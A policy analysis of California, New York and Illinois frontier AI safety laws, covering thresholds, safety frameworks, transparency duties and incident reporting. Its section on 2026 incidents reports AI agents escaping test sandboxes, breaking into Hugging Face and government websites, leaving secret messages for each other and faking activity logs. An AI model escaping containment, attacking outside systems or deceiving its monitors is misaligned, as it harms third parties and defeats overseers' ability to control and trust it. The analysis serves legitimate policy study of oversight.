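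The statutes also have only one level of catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes degrees of lost control, up to the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". The statutes put that outcome in the same category as an accident that seriously injures 51 people. Developers may set several levels of danger in their own frameworks, but the law does not require stricter precautions for the worst ones.

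### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois both use California's definition of catastrophic risk. The differences are mostly about which organizations and places the laws reach.

| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No stated limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Stated limit only for the duty to file a disclosure statement |
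| Academic research | No exemption | Colleges and universities in the state | No exemption |
| Government bodies | No definition of "person" | Outside the definition of "person" | Outside the definition of "person" |
| Giving outsiders a model mainly for research | Can count as deployment | Can count as deployment | Does not count as deployment |

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only for their academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium (New York State Senate, 2026). A university in Massachusetts would not be exempt, nor would a company that a New York professor started. The exemption has little effect for now, since few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed has no such exemption (Illinois General Assembly).

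New York's limit on location is more important. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use operates partly in the state, so the limit excludes almost no commercial product. But it could exclude a model that a company trains in Texas, uses only in its California offices and never releases. California's law has no such limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concluded that it may apply to developers outside the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggested that New York's narrower wording may make its law easier to defend in court. However, that wording also weakens the law's coverage of models that companies do not release.

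A small difference in wording could affect companies that build on other developers' models. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model has not used that much computing power itself, so it seems to have no duties. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably means the same thing, but it leaves more room to argue that the startup is covered because of the computing power the original developer used.

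### Who falls outside

A company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. With so little revenue, it would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, which include a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not use it against a smaller company that ignored these duties.

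Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. It shows whether the company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but so does being able to pay for a training run of this size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. That test suited the law's purpose better, and would have covered a rich laboratory with no customers.

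None of the three laws exempts foreign companies or open models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the statutes define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying. A Chinese company above both thresholds would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI, at least in California. It would also have them in New York once someone there ran the model.

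The laws may not affect such a company much in practice. A state would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no offices or assets in the United States, and it could do nothing about copies of its models that people had already downloaded. These models are also widely used. The Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) reported that Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models and that European firms such as Siemens were experimenting with Chinese ones. Fortune reported that the US coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its agent, Composer 2.

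**Efficient models.** In 2025, a strong model could be trained with far less computing power than the legal threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used about 3% of it, though the company's newer models may have used much more. Chinese developers have had a strong reason to get more from less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not "simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead.

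Other models soon catch up with the ones the laws cover. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. If a leading American developer has to assess a dangerous new ability, an open model may well have the same ability six or seven months later, and its developer may have no duty to assess anything. Disclosure by the leading companies could still provide a useful warning, but other people would have only about half a year to prepare.

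A lower threshold would still miss some models. California's AB 1 proposes 10^25 operations, which Epoch AI estimated at least 33 publicly disclosed models had reached, but Kimi K2 would fall below that too.

### The case for a simple threshold

Critics of fixed computing-power thresholds have a strong point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes one of them, Hooker, who calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between computing power and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. But a law needs some way to decide whom it covers, and the alternatives also have problems.

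A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can also check a computing total, at least roughly, from the number of chips and the length of the run. A threshold also keeps the burden small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defended this approach by arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

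That advantage is shrinking. Extending current trends, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while efficient models with dangerous abilities stay below it. The revenue test should keep the number of companies with heavy duties small, but it doesn't bring in the models that the threshold misses.

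One alternative is to count the computation used to run a model as well as to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. This might track ability better, but the amount used on each answer can vary between customers, and a developer could not know its total before release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which proposes rules for conference papers, offers a more practical definition. It would treat a model as "frontier" if it passes a computing threshold or if there is evidence of a dangerous ability, such as help with weapons or autonomous hacking. In a statute, the second test would need someone other than the developer to look for the evidence, because otherwise a small company could avoid regulation by never testing its models.

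Ansari thinks the research supports using thresholds as a first screen, with other rules for what happens after training. This is the most convincing position, because heavy use of computing power is a sensible reason to start examining a company, but low use is not good evidence that a model is safe.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of models and developers each year, starting by January 1, 2027, which allows for some correction. The department must favor definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favor another computing threshold over a test of abilities. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, including whether "a single incident" is still the right test.

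## What must companies publish about safety?

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers its frontier models, and a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. California put these duties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and New York and Illinois copied most of that section.

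| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a yearly review | Anyone |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Risk summaries within that report | Large frontier developers | By the same date | Anyone |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule | State officials |

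### The frontier AI framework

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. It must explain what thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards the company applies as a result, and how the company reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The remaining topics are the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, the use of national and international standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

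A threshold usually describes something a model can do. The framework that OpenAI (2026) published for the California law on May 28 has three tiers for most kinds of risk. At the second tier for weapons, a model can give a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. At the third, it can either help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without human involvement. California allows such tiers but does not require them, so another company could probably set its only threshold where OpenAI's third tier begins.

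SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that the document be specific enough for an outsider to check. New York's wording is a little stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the state's law, a broad power that California did not give its own agency, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. The department could use this power to decide how much detail is enough. Frameworks in Illinois will also have to cover ten topics.

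### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing is enough. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so a company could cite pressure from competitors. The statute also leaves the timing unclear. The 30 days seem to run from the change, which would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model and publish its justification three weeks later. A court might instead hold that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, because the duty is to comply with a published framework. The statute does not define "material" either.

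### Transparency reports

The basic transparency report need only give the company's web address, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

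Companies can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. This keeps compliance costs low, especially for developers whose system cards were already thorough.

A company can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to react before the release. The company also has considerable control over which updates need a report, because its own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The enacted law requires the company to report the results of its assessment, but drops the July 2025 version's requirement to give reasons for a dangerous release.

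### Redactions and false statements

A company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the Attorney General demand that text, so an official who doubts a redaction may have to rely on general investigative powers or go to court.

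The law also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exception would usually cover an optimistic forecast, but not a claim to have run tests that never took place.

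This ban is broader than the other publication duties because it also covers statements outside the required documents. A misleading blog post or interview could violate it. Companies therefore take on some legal risk when they make voluntary statements, although they can still avoid it by saying less.

### Confidential summaries on internal use

Companies must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, so the public may learn nothing specific about the risks of a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research. To address this, California's law requires large developers to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and communicates in writing. In New York, the summaries go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule.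 In Illinois, quarterly summaries to the state's emergency management agency begin in January 2028, according to a timeline in Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026).

The state receives "a summary of any assessment" written by the company, not the assessment itself or the test results. A company that assesses less also has less to send. This is a weak basis for overseeing models that no outsider can use, particularly as companies use those models for more of their research.

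The summaries may describe weaknesses that an attacker or a rival could exploit, so there is good reason to keep them confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to staff who need to know. But the California Legislature may have restricted access too much. The statute expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries on internal use. The state's yearly public report on incidents need not cover them either. The legislators who have to decide whether the law is strong enough may therefore never see some of the most relevant evidence. New York, by contrast, lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

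### What the law leaves to the company

Suppose two developers each find that its new model can help a novice make a known pathogen. The first has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The second has promised to "consider additional safeguards as appropriate". Both meet to discuss safeguards, add the same filter and release their models the next day without outside testing. The first developer has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the danger to the public is the same.

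The law requires a company to describe its thresholds, tests and safeguards and to follow that description, but it sets no minimum for any of them. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Even when a promise is clear, a breach may be hard to establish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, whose grading of company frameworks appears below, thought it legally unclear what would count as a breach.

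OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mixes firm and loose wording. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. It also describes cautiously treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment", gives no figure for acceptable risk, and does not assign particular safeguards to each tier. It "may" consult outside experts. The process covers internally used models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. A court would struggle to identify a breach of much of this.

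OpenAI describes its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law, in a separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, and in 2026 it showed why the choice of document matters.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary, and it still described the two documents this way in July 2026.

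Earlier versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. But a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI.

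Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the general commitment. The company still promises to keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

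Anthropic kept some narrower promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

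The new policy also added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's public models and some internal ones and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. The reports give the public information that SB 53 does not require companies to publish, although companies must report some of it to officials.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that government action had been slow, and that one company could not meet the most demanding standards alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favorably. They preferred an honest statement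 of the company's limits to a promise it was unlikely to keep, though they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by then, but it did not prevent the change. It requires a company to follow, and to justify changes to, only the framework the company publishes under the statute. Those duties would have covered the pause commitment only if the Frontier Compliance Framework had also contained it. Even then, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons for changing the voluntary policy on the same day, though SB 53 did not require it to. The ban on false statements did apply to the voluntary policy, because it covers anything a developer claims about managing catastrophic risk, but openly withdrawing a promise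 is not a false statement.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The law does make it harder to abandon a commitment quietly, but only if the commitment is in the legal document, and the company chooses what goes there. A company with two documents has a reason to put the promises that are easiest to keep in the one the state can enforce.

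Anthropic's argument about competition also supports stronger laws. If competition keeps a developer from being much more careful than its rivals, holding each developer to its own promises will not help, and the one with the strictest framework will face the most legal risk. A common minimum standard would reduce that problem. According to the policy, the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund thought a company with this view should do more to campaign for regulation.

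### How the frameworks scored before the law

Many companies' frameworks were weak before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that 12 developers published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

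Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

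Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most had almost nothing on looking for dangers not yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. The duty to explain material changes is a direct response to this problem and one of the more useful parts of the law.

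The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some scores depended on judgment. The standard was demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. It also came from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the study. Anthropic and OpenAI have since written new documents to comply with SB 53, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law and do not measure its effect.

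### The case for flexible duties

There is no agreed way to measure risk, which weakened the case for SB 1047 and is also a good reason not to prescribe tests and thresholds by law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus on the best current methods. SB 53 and European law both call for risk assessment but leave most of the method unspecified.

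Risk is harder to estimate for a general-purpose AI model than for a nuclear reactor. Nuclear engineers can start with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor's core, and work backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They estimate the probability of each failure and combine the results. This requires listing the important failures in advance. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for an open-ended range of tasks and its mistakes may be hard to see in its output.

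Jackson and colleagues compared two leading proposals for estimating risk from AI. One sets out scenarios and estimates the risk along each path from hazard to harm. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If a statute had required either method in 2025, it might have committed companies to one that researchers later abandoned.

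Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports this caution. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic chose to be cautious given this uncertainty, but SB 53 allows another company to write a framework that treats the risk as low in the same situation.

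Because risk modeling is immature, the law's flexibility is easier to defend for tests and thresholds than for governance. In the 2025 grades, the best existing practices combined scored 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Companies don't need new ways to measure risk before they can appoint a senior risk officer, involve internal auditors or decide who can stop a release, and some developers already do some of these things. Yet SB 53 only requires a company to describe its governance practices, whatever they are.

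Legislators could also require clarity by bringing back SB 1047's rule on specific wording. Companies would still be free to choose their methods, and Illinois's auditors would have something definite to check.

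## Which incidents must be reported, and did the rules fit the break-ins of 2026?

Developers write their own safety frameworks, but California's SB 53 specifies which incidents they must report to the state. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which count only after harm has occurred. The list was first seriously tested in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, apparently without injuring anyone. A state official told legislators that OpenAI's case did not meet the law's threshold. Most of the break-ins probably did not, but OpenAI's may have, under the one category that does not require harm.

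### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of these events:

| Event | Harm required before it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone without authority accesses, changes or removes a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes a real event | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
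| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

These conditions leave out some very serious events. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to a death or an injury. The legislature added that condition when it narrowed the bill in September 2025. The whistleblower chapter of the same statute also covers thefts of weights that damage property.

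Frontier developers must report incidents regardless of their revenue, but only those involving frontier models. The statute encourages, but does not require, reports about foundation models trained with less computing power. It does not define "loss of control".

New York's law has the same four categories, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It differs mainly in how quickly a developer must report.

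### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a law enforcement or public safety agency |
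| State office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Illinois's law also provides for incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but most of its duties do not begin until January 2028.

New York requires a report within three days and California within 15, but New York's rule on when the period starts may matter more than its shorter deadline. California's period starts when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company could argue that it has discovered only a strange event, and that the period will not start until its lawyers decide what kind of event it was. New York's period starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

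The 24-hour rule is less useful than it sounds in either state because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories require that somebody has already been harmed. Suppose a developer found that a model had escaped and was preparing to attack a hospital's computers. If nobody had yet been hurt and the model had not deceived the developer, SB 53 would not require a warning.

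New York's law also explicitly requires a company that has warned the police to report to the state office within 72 hours. California's law is less clear about whether the urgent report replaces the ordinary one, so the Office of Emergency Services might not hear directly about the most dangerous incidents.

### What the reports contain and who can read them

A California report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, say when it first noticed a problem, or describe what it has fixed. It may amend the report later if it learns more.

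Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential online portal where both developers and members of the public can file reports. A victim could therefore report a break-in even if the developer did not. But Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers, and a victim may not know that an AI model was responsible.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, as it does the summaries on internal use. Officials may share the reports within government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Everyone else must rely on a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes identifying details. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to remove much of the detail to keep them anonymous. The summary will also omit events that the companies did not have to report and that nobody else reported.

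The state could eventually receive even less. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule does not send reports to California. This would spare companies filing twice, but California would depend on federal officials to share what they learned.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between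 July 9 and July 13.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. In August, OpenAI's representative told legislators that the company had found no evidence that the models had accessed OpenAI customers' data, or Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale.

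METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found behavior that bears directly on SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported METR's finding that the agents (copies of the models working on their own) had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told legislators that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, so Claude reached those systems without breaking out. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organizations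 had names similar to those of the test's intended targets.

By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Its September 2026 post "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" judged the models' behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta's break-in became public in August through a CNN report, and Google's in September through a report in The Indian Express.

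More cases emerged as OpenAI investigated. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company had sent notices to 100 outside organizations by September 30. The notices covered cases in which models had bypassed an organization's security controls, might have disrupted an online service or had otherwise harmed a website or service. The models had also gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

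### Were the break-ins reportable?

None of these accounts describes the theft of a frontier model's weights. Even if the models had copied weights from another company, the clause on model weights would have applied only if someone had died or been injured. The clause on catastrophic harm does not apply either, because none of the disclosed damage came close to a billion dollars.

The loss-of-control category comes closer to fitting, but it also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models left the environment meant to contain them and attacked a company they had no permission to access, which most people would call a loss of control. OpenAI's John Lindsay told legislators that the phrase has technical and legal meanings that depend, for example, on whether the model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. That argument could matter in another case,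 but it makes no difference here because of the death or injury condition. Without that condition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report.

The deception category is the difficult one. At the August 10 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Bauer-Kahan had earlier described the threshold in terms of deaths, serious injuries and billion-dollar losses, and neither of them mentioned the deception category. The legislators' briefing paper had described reportable incidents only as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED's description of the law also omitted deception. METR's findings about faked logs came out later in August.

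KQED also wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with reduced safeguards invites a model to conceal what it does, but the test gave the models a target other than OpenAI's own monitoring. If any hacking test fell under the exception, a developer could avoid the duty to report just by labeling a dangerous run a test.

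Faking activity logs fits the ordinary meaning of using deception to subvert monitoring. It is less clear whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just coordinated one against a real company. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, the damage was limited, and the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase. Although no one died, a court could reasonably decide either way. Given what METR found, a cautious developer should have reported the incident.

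Anthropic's cases are easier to judge. Its models did not hide what they were doing, and Guru said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the duty could not have applied to it. Meta's and Google's break-ins would count as reportable only if their models had deceived them in the way the statute describes or someone had been hurt.

| Category | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Would a near miss count? |
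|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No, because nobody was hurt | No | No |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable | No sign of it | Yes, if it showed a materially greater risk |

SB 53's reporting rules leave out some near misses. The day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted material on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The escape was an early warning that OpenAI's containment could fail, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it to the state unless the model had also deceived the company.

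### Did anyone report them?

Snow did not directly answer Bauer-Kahan's question about the portal. Snow said that OpenAI had not met the threshold and that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but did not say whether a company had filed a report under SB 53. Earlier in the hearing, Snow had said that the incidents came to light through "voluntary public disclosure", not through a legal duty. Reports are confidential, so a company could have filed one without the public knowing.

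The public learned more from voluntary disclosure than it would have under SB 53, as Bauer-Kahan acknowledged at the hearing. The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. A confidential report to the state would have done that only if officials had warned the other developers.

But companies choose when to disclose and how much. In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google and Meta did not mean their models had stayed contained, and the later disclosures proved it right. Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not made public, in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI also limited what investigators from METR and Redwood Research could examine. They covered the 18 days ending on July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well it had responded. The state's short report form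 would not fill that gap, because it has no question about what a company knew beforehand.

Attorney General Rob Bonta eventually used other powers to get answers. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29. The subpoena came more than two months after the company's first disclosure, so it is no substitute for prompt reporting.

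### What companies and officials said about the law

The break-ins changed OpenAI's public position. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor new models during training and testing for events such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. One expert thought such rules could protect OpenAI's lead by imposing costs that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, but monitoring a powerful model while it tries to hack is a modest precaution, and without it a company will detect few of the incidents it is supposed to report.

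Guru suggested that California reconsider the computing threshold because a model below the frontier was involved in one of Anthropic's break-ins. That involvement supports a separate threshold for incident reporting. Legislators may have good reason to exempt developers of smaller models from writing a safety framework, but a break-in does the same damage regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model.

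Officials disagreed about whether the law had failed. Bauer-Kahan said it left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about cyberattacks. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Governor Newsom's office said the law was meant to be updated as threats changed, and in September Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026).

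Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The question was whether a state law on catastrophic AI risk should require a report when a developer's own model breaks into another company without anyone telling it to. The spokesperson makes a fair point that an AI company, like any large business, deals with stolen passwords and fraudulent emails that have nothing to do with dangerous models, but nobody was asking for reports on those.

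### How much more should companies report?

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm the office that receives the reports. Lindsay said investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work through billions of agent actions. If developers had to report every action that looked like an attempt to get around a restriction, officials could miss the important cases among thousands of harmless ones. Ziosi and colleagues write that the decision about how to sort incident information will help shape how California manages risk for years.

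Judging by the 2026 figures, a narrower duty would probably be manageable. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 logs. OpenAI had 100 notices, but many of the incidents may have had the same cause, and a rule could let a company group them in one report. A state agency could reasonably handle even 100 separate reports if most were short. The rule would need to focus on what the model did, such as entering an outside system without permission, escaping a test environment or hiding its actions from its developer, and it could require a report even if no one was injured.

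A more serious objection is that reporting duties might discourage companies from testing their models or searching old logs. Lindsay argued that the right response to the Hugging Face attack was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". SB 53 penalizes the failure to report an incident, not the incident itself, which should reduce this problem. But a report may help the state bring another kind of case. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit gives companies a reason to interpret their reporting duties narrowly, and perhaps to search less thoroughly for incidents.

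Legislators could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to monitor risky tests and keep the logs, so that a company could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. They could also ask for a brief notice within a few days and let officials request a full account of the cases that matter. As KQED noted, California already requires companies to disclose when hackers have stolen people's personal data, so a duty to disclose a security failure would not be new to businesses there.

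New York may be able to go further without a new statute, because its Department of Financial Services can make rules requiring "additional reporting or publication" to promote safety and transparency, including more information after a critical safety incident. The department could try to require reports of near misses this way, although a developer might argue in court that the department cannot add events that the legislature left off the list. In California, the legislature would have to change the definition.

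## Who checks what the companies say?

As of December 2026, no frontier AI law in force requires an independent audit of what a company publishes about safety. New York's oversight office gains its powers in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. For now, the public depends mainly on employees who report problems and on outside evaluators the companies choose to let in.

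### Illinois's yearly audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) called Illinois's audit requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described it as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor will mostly check whether a company follows its own rules.

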